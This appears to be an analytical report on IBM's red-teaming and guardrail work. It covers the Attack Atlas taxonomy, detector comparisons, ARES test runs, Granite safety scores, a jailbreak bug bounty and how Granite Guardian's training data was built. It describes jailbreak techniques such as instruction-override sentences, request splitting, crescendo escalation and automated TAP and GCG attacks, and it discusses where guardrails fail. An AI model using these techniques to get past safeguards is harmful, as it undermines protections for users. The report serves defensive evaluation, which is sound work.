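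BERT did worse on XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words innocently, as in a question about how to kill slugs. It wrongly flagged 29% of them, even though its training data included other prompts from XSTest. Llama Guard 2 flagged none and still caught 75% of XSTest's harmful prompts. The researchers think larger models handle such cases better because they have learned from much more text. BERT's figure is uncertain because XSTest is small. The test portion probably contained about 50 harmless prompts, of which BERT flagged about 15.

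*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to 15 defences, including the first Granite Guardian, and added more datasets that BERT had not seen. On familiar datasets, BERT caught 92 percent of attacks with a precision of 97 percent, meaning that 97 percent of the prompts it flagged were attacks. On unfamiliar datasets, it caught 75 percent with a precision of only 47 percent. Precision fell partly because attacks were rarer in the unfamiliar data, but the published figures imply that BERT's false positive rate also rose, from about 0.5 percent to about 3 percent.

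Even so, BERT did better on unfamiliar data than several defences that need far more computing power. Zizzo and colleagues give two possible explanations. Public datasets may represent the variety of real attacks well, in which case a small detector is often good enough. Or large detectors may be better at recognising new attacks, but the public data is too limited to show it. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because almost all its attacks came from public datasets. New attacks from a red team that had not seen those datasets would be a better test.

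Both papers conclude that no single guardrail suits every application, partly because guardrails differ in how much memory and computation they need. BERT takes up about half a gigabyte of memory or less, while the larger version of Vicuna in the 2025 study takes up 26. SmoothLLM can require ten extra runs of a language model for each prompt, yet in the 2024 experiment it wrongly flagged 39% of the prompts in a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions.

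### The styles in IBM's catalogue and tools

By July 2025, IBM had added the styles to the AI Risk Atlas, where customers can read about them. IBM's *Social hacking attack risk for AI*, for example, repeats the 2024 definition almost word for word. The Atlas has six style entries instead of five because it lists the indirect variant separately, in IBM's *Indirect instructions attack risk for AI*. These six entries probably explain why the inference category grew from 12 to 18 risks between March and July.

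The separate entry is an improvement because a shop can look for direct instructions in its customers' messages, but it has to check its product reviews to find an instruction hidden in a review of fertiliser.

Other changes to the list left the styles beside older entries that overlap with them. IBM's *Prompt injection attack risk for AI* defines injection as manipulating the structure, instructions or information in a prompt, which covers nearly every style. A customer who counted incidents by entry could easily count the same incident twice.

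The style entries also describe the danger in almost identical words: the attack can change the model's behaviour to benefit the attacker, and the resulting content may cause harm. Like the rest of the Risk Atlas, they do not show which risks are common or severe, so a manager following the 2024 paper's advice on what to test first would have to find that information elsewhere.

AI Atlas Nexus contains a machine-readable version of the taxonomy called "ibm-attack-risk-atlas", which software can use to choose tests. IBM's *Risk to ARES Evaluation* documents an example from 28 November 2025:

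1. A developer entered a sentence that told a model to ignore its safety rules and asked for dangerous instructions.
2. A language model compared the sentence with the taxonomy and selected two styles, social hacking and direct instructions.
3. Nexus found a matching test for each style in ARES, IBM's red-teaming framework. One used jailbreaks written by people, and the other used plain requests.
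4. ARES ran both tests on a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model withstood 12 of 30 jailbreak prompts and 8 of 10 plain requests.

The selection in step 2 fits the 2024 definitions, but one sentence is a weak test. The scores are less reliable because ARES searched the replies for keywords, a method the Attack Atlas paper criticises. There were only ten plain requests, so one misjudged reply would change their score by ten percentage points. The example shows how the tools connect and is not a serious evaluation of the model.

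The six style entries do not cover attacks that use images, sound or several messages. IBM lists attacks on an agent's outside resources separately, among the agentic risks. ARES can run multi-turn attacks, so IBM's testing covers more than its list of styles. IBM's overview of Nexus lists eight catalogues as sources of its risks, but not the attack taxonomy, so a developer who relied on the overview might not know the taxonomy exists.

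### How it compares with other lists

Two better-known lists cover more than prompt attacks. Prompt injection is only one of the vulnerabilities in OWASP's top ten. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, describes what attackers do at each stage, including long before they write a prompt, such as searching published research to learn how an organisation uses machine learning. Neither list would help the garden shop's tester much with wording a test prompt, which is where the Attack Atlas is most useful. But a tester who used only the Attack Atlas would miss attacks that involve no prompt, such as tampering with training data.

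NIST (2025) organises attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. This is useful for planning a defence against a particular kind of attacker. But a guardrail model's only input is the message, which seldom shows who sent it or what the sender knows.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS for their limited treatment of agents and of the links between attacks and harmful content. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the criticism is reasonable and also applies to the Attack Atlas. IBM separates the style of an attack from its harm, which leaves users to work out which styles tend to produce which harms.

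X-Force Red, the IBM security team that tests customers' systems for a fee, may not use the Attack Atlas much. In IBM's *Evolving red teaming for AI environments*, the team says its method draws on NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP, but it does not list the Attack Atlas with them.

### How fast the list ages

*AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that attack methods develop alongside the technology. Rawat and colleagues likewise expected their taxonomy to change as researchers found new attacks and defences.

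The broad styles in IBM's taxonomy have lasted well so far. The library of 31 techniques in *AMT-X*, published in July 2026, still includes role-play, hypothetical scenarios and encoding. The main gap in IBM's list is techniques that need several turns of conversation, such as revealing a request bit by bit or escalating gradually, which *AMT-X* also includes.

Narrower entries in the taxonomy become outdated faster. A language stops being rare once developers train models on enough text in it, and a model update can make specialized tokens much less effective. Testers therefore cannot assume that an attack from 2024 still works, or that a model that resists it is safe from newer versions of the attack. They have to run the attacks again on current models to find out. MITRE (2026) is preparing software for such tests, which will let organisations simulate prompt injections against their own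 chatbots and choose which model to test.

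## How IBM attacks its own Granite models

IBM has few ways to learn about Granite's failures after a release. It cannot see what users type into downloaded copies. Under its terms, IBM also gets no usage data from watsonx.ai, its hosted service, according to its answers in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. It therefore relies on its own tests, paid testers, and outsiders who report problems.

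The transparency report is IBM's entry in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers 0 or 1 on each of 100 questions about what they disclose. IBM's answers date from around the middle of 2025, since they describe the full release of Granite 4.0 as still to come.

### Testing before a release

IBM starts testing a model while it is still in training. After the model has processed 2 to 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), IBM copies it and runs preliminary evaluations on the copy. If the copy performs well, IBM's staff can use it for development and early red teaming. Training continues until the model reaches its target performance, and then IBM runs final evaluations and another round of red teaming. The AI Ethics Board also reviews Granite models before release. About a week before the launch,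 IBM sends the weights (the trained parameters) to its commercial partners.

Early red teaming gives IBM time to change the later stages of training. But an early copy may behave quite differently from the finished model, because IBM does its safety training near the end. In 2025, IBM said it dealt with safety risks during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That stage may remove weaknesses found in the early copy or introduce new ones.

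### AttaQ and the release threshold

Every Granite release has to pass a numerical safety test, according to IBM's answers. The test uses AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions that IBM Research has published. The questions cover seven categories of harm, and IBM holds back a model whose average score across the categories is below 0.8. IBM reported these scores for Granite 3.0 8B Instruct, where higher is better:

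| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Leaks of personal information | 0.81 |

The average is about 0.85, so the model passed. IBM does not explain in these answers how it scores replies, so a score of 0.81 doesn't necessarily mean that 81 percent of the replies were safe.

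A published threshold is useful because outsiders can run the same questions and check the result. But an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.2 in the seventh would average 0.8 and pass.

Because the questions are public, they may also be in Granite's training data, which would make the scores too high. IBM told Stanford that it had not measured the overlap between training and test data for the Granite 3 models, and it lost a point for this. IBM said it would publish the figures for Granite 4.

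The threshold also covers few risks. When Stanford asked which risks IBM considers in developing Granite, IBM listed the same seven categories. The AI Risk Atlas lists far more. Many of them, such as unclear legal responsibility, have little to do with how a model answers a question, but others do. The garden shop's chatbot could pass AttaQ and still invent a returns policy or follow an instruction hidden in a review. IBM also ran TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, but named no minimum score for it.

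### Granite's published safety scores

IBM's model cards give safety scores for Granite 4.0 (*Granite-4.0-H-Small*) and Granite 4.1 (*granite-4.1-3b*). SALAD-Bench is another safety benchmark, and the Tulu3 score averages several safety tests. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Released | AttaQ | SALAD-Bench | Tulu3 safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 Micro | October 2025 | 86.05 | 97.06 | – |
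| 4.0 H Micro | October 2025 | 84.44 | 96.28 | – |
| 4.0 H Tiny | October 2025 | 86.61 | 97.77 | – |
| 4.0 H Small | October 2025 | 86.64 | 97.30 | – |
| 4.1 3B | April 2026 | 81.88 | 93.95 | 66.84 |
| 4.1 8B | April 2026 | 81.19 | 95.80 | 75.57 |
| 4.1 30B | April 2026 | 85.76 | 96.41 | 78.19 |

Scores mostly fell from Granite 4.0 to 4.1. The clearest comparison is between 4.0 Micro and 4.1 3B, which have the same number of layers and embedding size, judging by the architecture table in IBM's *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny*. The newer model scored about four points lower on AttaQ and three lower on SALAD-Bench. If the SALAD-Bench score is the percentage of prompts handled safely, unsafe replies roughly doubled, from 3 in 100 to 6 in 100.

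In the 4.1 card, IBM does not discuss the drop, but it says it improved the model's instruction following. A model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. A change in how IBM ran the tests could also explain part of the drop. If IBM still applies its 2025 threshold, the 8B model passed by just over one point.

IBM also gave Stanford an AttaQ score of 8.15 without naming the model, but this figure is probably a mistake. It is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it would have blocked the release.

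A model's safety also depends on its system prompt. On 7 October 2025, five days after it released Granite 4.0, IBM added a default system prompt to a compressed version of H Small to make its replies more professional, accurate and safe, according to IBM's *Granite Quantized Models*. A developer who replaces that prompt, as the garden shop would to keep its chatbot talking about plants, may lose some of the protection.

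The current models are harder to assess. The card for IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026) has 20 rows of results for the three sizes of Granite 4.2, covering coding, tool use, reasoning, conversation and long documents, but none covers safety. The scores for 4.1 are a poor substitute because, although the two 8B models share a base, IBM trained the newer one to reason before it answers and gave it a new final phase of training for helpfulness, conversational quality and safety.

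IBM warns that Granite 4.2 may still give unsafe replies and that its visible reasoning may contain unpolished thoughts. IBM recommends using Granite Guardian alongside the model. On its trust page, IBM says Granite language models outperform similar models on core safety benchmarks, but it gives no scores there and does not name the other models.

### Speech and vision models

IBM has tested some of its other Granite models differently. For Granite-speech, a model that takes both audio and text, the testers paired harmful written instructions from AttaQ and two other public datasets with audio clips. *Granite-speech* (2025) reports two rounds. In the first, the audio was quiet noise, and the model repeated the written instruction word for word without carrying it out. In the second, the audio had real content, and the model repeated the instruction and then transcribed the audio.

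The developers conclude that the speech model keeps the strong refusal behaviour of its underlying text model. The evidence for this is limited, because repeating an instruction is different from refusing it, and the model may have treated the instruction as more text to transcribe. The harmful instruction was also always written, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would respond if a caller spoke it aloud.

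For the vision model, the developers treated safety as a classification task, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether something is unsafe. *Granite Vision* (2025) gives two scores for the ordinary model, 78.0 and 86.0. The developers then found attention heads (small components inside the model) that were useful for telling safe from unsafe content. Using "safety vectors" from these heads raised the scores to 80.7 and 96.2.

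This shows that the model can often recognise unsafe material, which is useful for building a detector. But a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. The developers also looked only at the "unsafe" category. If that means all the test items were unsafe, a model that labelled everything unsafe would score perfectly.

### The four parts of an ARES test

AttaQ is a fixed list, so it cannot take advantage of a model's replies. IBM uses ARES for attacks that can, and for large numbers of single-message attacks. (Amazon and the British company Faculty have unrelated systems with the same name.) IBM's *ARES documentation* divides a test into four parts:

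- **Target:** the system under attack, such as a model on the tester's own computer, a hosted model or an agent
- **Goals:** what the attacker wants the target to do
- **Strategy:** how the attacker tries to get it
- **Evaluation:** how the tester decides whether the attack worked

For the garden shop, the target would be the chatbot with its system prompt. One goal might be to obtain another customer's address, and the strategy might be to pose as a courier. The tester might first add an invented customer to the shop's records, so that the evaluation could search the reply for that customer's address.

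A tester can change one part and keep the others the same. For example, the shop could run identical attacks with and without Guardian in front of the chatbot to measure how much Guardian helps. *AI Robustness Evaluation System*, IBM's public description of the tool, describes a similar exercise that tests Guardian against human-written jailbreaks, encoded prompts and "crescendo" attacks, which escalate over several messages.

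The strategies differ in how much effort they take. The simplest sends the harmful request unchanged. Another puts the request inside a known jailbreak and sends it once. In an adaptive attack, a language model can write the messages. A strategy called a tree of attacks tries several versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. ARES can also search for the meaningless strings that the Attack Atlas calls specialized tokens. The developers of ARES include Ambrish Rawat and Giulio Zizzo, who led *Attack Atlas* and *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*.

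ARES has 19 public plug-ins, some of which connect it to other red-teaming tools, including garak. It also tests for vulnerabilities in OWASP's top ten. IBM lists eight of the ten as supported, but only two, prompt injection and misinformation, have ready examples. An example for a third is available on request, and five are still in progress. IBM does not support the supply chain category, which is reasonable because sending prompts to a model is a poor way to detect tampering with the software around it.

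A red-teaming tool can prove that an attack works, but it can't prove that an AI is secure, because an attack that nobody tried may still succeed. IBM therefore overstates what ARES can do when it promises that users will "know for certain" whether their AI is secure.

### From a named risk to a verdict

IBM's example of 28 November 2025, in which Nexus matched a sentence to two attack styles, also shows how a named risk becomes an ARES test. The target was not a Granite model, but the process would be the same. Once Nexus had selected "social hacking attack", the test went as follows:

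1. Nexus looked up the risk in a mapping between its catalogue and ARES. The mapping supplied a strategy, which was to use jailbreaks written by people, and an evaluator, which was a keyword search.
2. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote ten goals for the attack in about six seconds.
3. ARES combined the goals with the jailbreaks to make 30 prompts and sent them to the target, which took 45 seconds.
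4. The evaluator searched the replies for signs of refusal, which gave an attack success rate of 60 percent.
5. ARES saved the prompts, replies and verdicts, along with a summary report.

Nexus then did the same for "direct instructions attack". It again had ten goals generated, and ARES sent them without a jailbreak. The success rate was 20 percent. The whole run took less than a minute and a half, so a developer could easily repeat it after every change to a model.

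The success rate was three times as high with the jailbreaks, but it is too early to conclude that they caused the increase. Nexus generated the goals separately for each test, so the first ten may have been easier to achieve than the second ten. Sending the same goals with and without the jailbreaks would be a fairer comparison.

The run's results also depend heavily on choices outside the risk catalogue. The catalogue supplied the risk, but the mapping determined the strategy and the evaluator, and a language model generated the goals. Two companies could test for the same risk with different mappings and get very different success rates.

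IBM has disclosed much less about its use of ARES on Granite. On the trust page, IBM mentions single-shot and adaptive multi-turn attacks, but it doesn't give the goals, strategies, evaluators, number of attempts or results. Outsiders can run their own tests because Granite and ARES are open, but they can't check IBM's tests.

### Outside testers

IBM also pays two security companies to red team some Granite models before release, according to its answers to Stanford CRFM. Robust Intelligence, a Cisco company, provides an automated red-teaming tool. HiddenLayer has red teamed Granite Vision by hand. This supplements the yes-or-no test because people can try attacks that a fixed dataset lacks.

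IBM says it has no control over what these companies find. But they send their results directly to IBM, and Stanford's questions do not require IBM to publish them. IBM's answers name both companies but include none of their findings, so customers cannot tell how Granite performed in the tests.

IBM has also given early access to Salesforce and to the operators of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. They share their rankings with IBM privately, and IBM can then keep a model off the public leaderboard. Published rankings may therefore leave out models that did badly, though this concerns general performance more than safety. In 2025, IBM did not work with any government body or AI safety institute on evaluations of Granite after its release.

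### The HackerOne bug bounty

Before the bug bounty, IBM already had a scheme for reporting unsafe replies from its products, but it excluded replies obtained through adversarial attacks. For the new programme, IBM hired HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with independent security researchers.

The programme probably began around September 2025. On 4 September, IBM's general policy on reporting security flaws still ruled out bounties. By 26 September, the policy allowed individual teams to set up limited award schemes, and in the Granite 4.0 announcement on 2 October, IBM called the partnership recent.

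IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* describes a programme in which researchers invited by HackerOne try to jailbreak Granite. They do this in settings that resemble business use, with Granite Guardian switched on. IBM offers up to $100,000 in total rewards, which its answers to Stanford describe as the limit for the first year.

IBM keeps Guardian on because it sees little point in paying for attacks that Guardian already stops. HackerOne says researchers can look for flaws in either the model or the guardrail. IBM also planned to exclude commonly reported attacks so that researchers would look for new ones. It planned to run campaigns on particular risks later.

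This design suits a customer who follows IBM's advice and uses Guardian. It is less informative for someone who runs Granite alone, because an attack that gets past the model but not Guardian earns nothing. It also can't produce a reliable attack success rate, because researchers report their successes, common attacks don't count, and failed attempts may leave no record.

A team at IBM Research, with experts in policy, safety, security and governance, monitors the reports and uses them to generate synthetic data for aligning Granite (teaching it to behave as intended). One successful jailbreak could lead to many training examples. A successful attack in this programme has to get past Guardian as well as the language model, but neither company says explicitly that IBM will also use the reports to retrain Guardian.

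Both announcements came out before the first researchers started, so they contain no results. In late November 2026, IBM's trust page described the work with ARES but did not mention the bounty. To judge the programme, a customer would need to know how many researchers took part, how many valid jailbreaks they found, how much IBM paid, and whether the same attacks still work on current models.

### The 0.03 percent jailbreak rate

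In the bounty announcement, IBM Research also says that attackers jailbreak a Granite model paired with Guardian 0.03 percent of the time on HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark of harmful behaviours that attackers try to elicit. IBM Research does not say there which versions of Granite and Guardian it tested, which attacks it used, how many attempts it made or who judged the replies.

A rate of 0.03 percent is about one success in 3,300 attempts, and even allowing for rounding, it requires at least 2,900. HarmBench has only a few hundred behaviours, and a single success in 400 attempts would give a rate of 0.25 percent. IBM must therefore have pooled results from several attack methods, several models or repeated attempts, unless it calculated the figure in another way.

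Another way to estimate the share of attacks that get past both Granite and Guardian would be to multiply their failure rates. If 3 percent of attacks succeed against Granite and Guardian misses 1 percent of all attacks, the product is 0.03 percent. This is valid only if the two failures are independent. A prompt that disguises a request well enough to get past Granite may also be more likely to get past Guardian, which is itself a Granite model. If Guardian missed 10 percent of the attacks that succeed against Granite, the true rate would be 0.3 percent.

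Pooling can also hide a dangerous attack. If a tester used ten methods equally often and only one ever worked, that method's success rate would be ten times the average, and a real attacker would choose it. The measured rate could also be low by chance. If IBM saw one success in 3,300 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.17 percent, or about one in 600.

The choice of judge could raise or lower the measured success rate. HarmBench comes with its own classifier to decide whether an attack worked, but a tester can use another language model, a keyword search or people instead. If IBM counted an attack as failed whenever Guardian flagged the message, a guardrail that blocked everything would have reduced the success rate to zero. Readers therefore need to see the figure alongside the share of harmless messages that the same set-up blocked and the success rate for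 Granite without Guardian.

The claim may well be broadly right, because a second model that looks for attacks should stop many of them, especially well-known ones from a public benchmark. But the claim applies to models from 2025 or earlier and to attacks that may not have been designed to get past Guardian. Even if each attempt had only a 0.03 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

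### Where IBM lost points for transparency

IBM advertises that it ranked first in the Stanford index. The index measures how much a developer discloses, so a developer can earn a point by admitting that it doesn't do something. For example, Stanford CRFM gave IBM a point for confirming that it does not coordinate evaluations with governments. A high score is therefore good evidence of openness but only indirect evidence of safety.

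IBM did well on the questions about risk. It earned points for listing the risks it considers, publishing its AttaQ scores, giving outsiders the means to reproduce them, stating its release threshold and naming its outside testers. Of the 62 indicators that run from researchers' access to government commitments, it lost points on only five:

- the overlap between training data and test data
- code and prompts for reproducing tests of its safety training
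- Granite's use by country
- the largest businesses that use Granite
- how often IBM enforces its acceptable use policy

The second of these matters most for red teaming. IBM told Stanford that it uses supervised fine-tuning against all seven AttaQ risks but does not measure those risks beforehand. It said that tests designed for finished models are unsuitable for a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Stanford accepted this explanation for the indicator on whether the mitigations work, but gave no point for reproducibility.

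IBM could measure how much its safety examples help by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model, one with the examples and one without, and running AttaQ on both. IBM is right that the base model itself would be a poor comparison, since it may continue a question instead of answering it. A similar pair of models, trained with and without the examples made from the bounty reports, would show whether training on red teamers' findings makes Granite harder to attack.

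## Turning attacks into training data

A guardrail model learns from examples that come with the right answer. The first Granite Guardian learned from prompts and responses that people labelled, and from synthetic examples that language models wrote. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) explain how they made both. Ten of the 13 people who wrote *Attack Atlas* also worked on Guardian, which made it easy for them to use the taxonomy in creating the training data.

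### What people labelled

IBM hired DataForce, a data-labelling company, whose annotators labelled about 10,000 prompt-response pairs in three rounds.

The first round covered 7,000 pairs. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic collected many of them by asking people to provoke harmful replies from its models, so the data comes partly from red teaming, though not IBM's. The researchers kept only the opening message of each conversation and had either one of two Granite models or Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, write a new response. Without the later messages, Guardian could not learn from these pairs to recognise an attack that builds up over a conversation.

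Three annotators independently labelled each pair. They marked the prompt and the response separately as safe or unsafe, then assigned both to categories. Separate labels are necessary because a harmful prompt can get a harmless response. If someone asks the garden shop's chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog and the chatbot refuses, the prompt is unsafe and the response is safe.

The researchers report how far the annotators agreed on each category, where 1 is perfect agreement:

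| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical behaviour | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Other | 0.892 | 0.811 |
| Sexual content | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| Bias | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Violence | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Profanity | 0.817 | 0.842 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.725 | 0.670 |
| Refusal by the AI | – | 0.689 |

Jailbreaking has the lowest figure in both columns. The researchers do not name the statistic, so it is unclear how bad this is. If 0.725 is simple percentage agreement, annotators disagreed about jailbreaking in more than a quarter of comparisons. If it is corrected for chance agreement, many researchers would call it good.

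The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. They define jailbreaking as manipulating an AI to produce harmful, undesired or inappropriate content, with the example of a user who wants help with hacking in order to save humanity. An annotator could reasonably put that under unethical behaviour. Responses are harder to label as jailbreaking because a response does not manipulate anyone. The finished Guardian checks for jailbreaking only in prompts. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that annotators had little incentive to work through the subcategories thoroughly.

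*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), the shorter conference version, describes two rules for choosing a label when annotators disagree. The strict rule counts a prompt as unsafe if at least two of the three annotators said so, and the relaxed rule needs only one. Suppose each annotator mislabels 5 percent of harmless prompts and 20 percent of unsafe ones, independently of the others. The relaxed rule would then mislabel 14 percent of harmless prompts and less than 1 percent of unsafe ones. The strict rule would mislabel less than 1 percent of harmless prompts but 10 percent of unsafe ones. The researchers tried both rules but do not explain which labels they used to train the released models.

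IBM describes the 18 annotators it lists as socioeconomically diverse. They differ in ethnicity, and those who gave their age range from 24 to 55, but 15 have at least a bachelor's degree. All are in the United States, eight of them in Florida, and customers in other countries may have different standards for profanity or bias.

### Pairs that confused an early model

The researchers trained an early version of Guardian on the first round of labels and ran it on about 11,000 more examples from the same source. It gave each response an "unsafe" score and a "safe" score. The researchers then picked 1,000 pairs for people to label, prioritizing those whose two scores were close.

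This method, known as uncertainty sampling, saves money. Paying three people to label a compost recipe achieves little if the early model is already 99 percent sure that the recipe is safe. Their labels are much more useful for advice on mixing weedkillers if the model is only 51 percent sure about it.

In practice, the selection was only partly based on uncertainty. The early model classified just 409 of the responses as unsafe, and the researchers wanted 400 of those to keep the sample reasonably balanced, so they took nearly all of them, including any that the model was confident about. They could be much more selective with the other 600, which came from more than 10,000 responses that the model had classified as safe.

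Uncertainty sampling also can't find mistakes that a model makes with confidence. If the early Guardian had given a new kind of jailbreak a high "safe" score, no annotator would have seen it. Red teaming is better suited to finding such cases. The researchers also ranked pairs by the model's uncertainty about the response, so a confusing prompt with an obviously safe reply had little chance of selection.

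In the third round, DataForce labelled about 2,000 pairs from the synthetic data.

### From a list of harms to disguised requests

To generate harmful prompts, the researchers first wrote a taxonomy of four groups, 13 subgroups and 53 specific topics, one of which appears twice.

| Group | Subgroups | Topics | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 15 | Medical information, internal communications |
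| Misinformation | 2 | 9 | False news, unreliable financial advice |
| Harmful language | 4 | 11 | Caste discrimination, insults |
| Malicious uses | 4 | 18 | Illegal trade, cruelty to animals |

The researchers adapted this taxonomy from earlier academic work rather than from the AI Risk Atlas, which informed Guardian's development in general. The taxonomy also doesn't match Guardian's built-in criteria. For example, it includes copyright violations, which have no criterion of their own and could only count as general harm.

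Two versions of Mixtral then wrote requests that a language model should refuse, five at a time, on each topic. The choice of topics can affect what Guardian learns. Discrimination has seven topics and cyberattacks have one, so if Mixtral wrote equally often on each topic, Guardian was trained on seven times as many requests about discrimination as about cyberattacks. A few topics, including depression and emotional coping strategies, are odd choices for requests that a model should refuse. A detector trained on badly written examples on these topics might flag people who were only looking for comfort.

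Next, the researchers had a language model disguise the plain requests. They collected 24 rewriting strategies from the Attack Atlas and other research. These included splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, placing it in a historical setting, and dictating the format of the answer. Each rewritten prompt had to ask for the same harmful information but be harder to detect.

The researchers either rewrote a request with each of the 24 strategies in turn or gave the model three random strategies to combine. One pass through the taxonomy with both versions of Mixtral would produce 530 plain requests, and rewriting each with every strategy would produce 12,720 disguised ones. There are also 2,024 possible sets of three strategies. IBM has not published the actual totals.

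### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A detector trained on data where "kill" appears mostly in harmful examples may learn to flag the word. The researchers therefore had Mixtral write harmless prompts that look harmful, using ten types from the XSTest test set. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, requests for definitions, questions about historical events, and violent verbs with harmless targets. Others involve public information, the private details of fictional characters, or discrimination against groups that do not exist.

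For example, suppose Mixtral wrote the question "How do I kill the ivy that is strangling my apple tree?" It would have gone through these steps:

1. The researchers gave Mixtral a description and examples of one type, in this case harmless targets. Mixtral returned five questions, including this one.
2. Three models answered the question in three versions: as written, with a note asking the model to comply, and with a note asking it to refuse. This could produce nine responses. One might recommend cutting the stems near the ground, while another might decline to discuss killing.
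3. If a resulting pair was among the 2,000 or so that went to DataForce, three annotators labelled it. They should have marked the question as safe, along with both of these responses, and put the refusal in its own category.
4. The researchers turned the pair into a training example by adding a definition of harm and the correct answer, which is "No".
5. Guardian learned from this example together with harmful requests that use similar words, so it could not get both right just by looking for "kill".

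If one of the nine responses had recommended pouring petrol on the roots, the annotators should have marked that response as unsafe but the question as safe. For pairs that never went to DataForce, the researchers presumably labelled the prompt according to what they had asked Mixtral to write. They had asked for a harmless question, so they would have counted the ivy question as harmless even if Mixtral had misunderstood the task.

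### Attacks on Mixtral and Granite

The researchers also built a separate set of jailbreaks. They started with seed examples for selected categories of the Attack Atlas, including social engineering, and used automated attacks on Mixtral and Granite to produce more. For this they extended two existing methods, TAP and GCG. TAP is the tree of attacks that ARES also offers, and GCG searches for the meaningless strings that the Attack Atlas calls specialized tokens.

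Both methods test their prompts on a target model, so the researchers could check that the attacks worked. Padhi and colleagues call this a "first line of validation" in the conference version. The check is useful because a language model asked to invent jailbreaks can easily write prompts that don't work.

But attacks from such tools are often alike. Rawat and colleagues had found a few months earlier that TAP produces too little variety and sometimes drifts from the attacker's goal. They also warned that the generated prompts contain traces of the tool, the target model and the examples the tool started from. A detector might learn to recognise these traces and miss a jailbreak that a person wrote from scratch.

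To add variety, the researchers generated more prompts by having a language model identify harmful things an attacker might want and then add adversarial elements to the request. A sample of all these prompts was then labelled for jailbreak risk. The researchers call the labelling meticulous but do not mention who did it or how often the labellers agreed.

The data also leaves out some disguises, such as requests in rare languages, because IBM trained Guardian only on English.

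### Why a failed attack still counts

In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat and colleagues define a jailbreak by its result, as a prompt that gets past all of a model's safeguards and causes unsafe output, so one prompt could be a jailbreak against Mixtral and not against Granite. Padhi and colleagues label prompts by intent instead. Their definition covers text that attempts to manipulate an AI, so a failed attack is still a positive example.

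This fits the advice in *Attack Atlas* that guardrails should block failed attempts too, but anyone counting jailbreaks should know which definition they are using. If a red teamer sends the garden shop's chatbot 200 attacks and 14 succeed, only those 14 are jailbreaks under the *Attack Atlas* definition, while Guardian should flag all 200.

A sender's intent is hard to judge from a single message. One of the Guardian paper's examples of jailbreaking is a polite question, asked out of curiosity, about the rules people commonly follow when choosing passwords. A thief might ask this, but so might someone preparing a security course. The prompt contains no role-play, code or other obvious trick. Guardian has no information about who sent the message, so it must flag the question for both people or for neither.

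The training data may make Guardian more likely to raise false alarms on harmless role-play. The ten types of look-alike prompt mostly teach it that an alarming word or topic can be harmless. None specifically covers harmless uses of an attack style, such as a parent asking the chatbot to pretend to be a talking sunflower. The data included many role-plays with harmful intent and may have included few innocent ones. In IBM's documentation, Guardian flags a request to play a rude doctor, which is consistent with this.

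IBM's published jailbreak results do not show how common such false alarms are. Padhi and colleagues report that Guardian 3.0 caught every jailbreak prompt in the ToxicChat dataset, and IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* reports a recall of 0.84 for the next version. Neither figure comes with a false positive rate for jailbreak detection. An outside test, *Poly-Guard* (2025), reports false positives, but for cybersecurity topics. The 5-billion-parameter Guardian flagged 5.4 percent of harmless items about malware and at most 0.5 percent of those in the other cybersecurity categories.

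### Wrong answers about documents

The researchers needed different data to teach Guardian to check answers that a chatbot draws from documents. They started with HotPotQA and SQuAD 2.0, two public sets of questions with matching passages and correct answers, then had a language model write faulty versions of these examples.

In the researchers' example, the passages describe the folk singer Peggy Seeger as an American who lived in Britain for more than 30 years. She was married to Ewan MacColl, whose birth name was James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of James Henry Miller's wife, and the correct answer is American. The example includes three kinds of failure:

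- **Ungrounded answer:** she is British. This is plausible because the passage mentions Britain, but it is wrong.
- **Irrelevant answer:** she has lived in Britain for more than 30 years. This is true but does not answer the question.
- **Irrelevant context:** someone asks for the name of Seeger's father, which the passages do not contain.

The ungrounded answer is a good training example because a detector has to connect Miller with MacColl, MacColl with Seeger, and Seeger with her nationality to catch it. It can't catch the answer by looking for unfamiliar words. For groundedness, the researchers also used two datasets of sentence pairs, MNLI and SNLI, which record whether one sentence follows from another.

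The researchers could label these examples with little effort because they had asked for a particular fault and knew the correct answer. But some labels will be wrong if the model wrote a good answer when asked for a bad one. The passages are also mostly encyclopedic. A returns policy with exceptions for sale items and living plants may produce different mistakes, so the garden shop should test Guardian on its own documents.

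### What "informed by internal red-teaming" means

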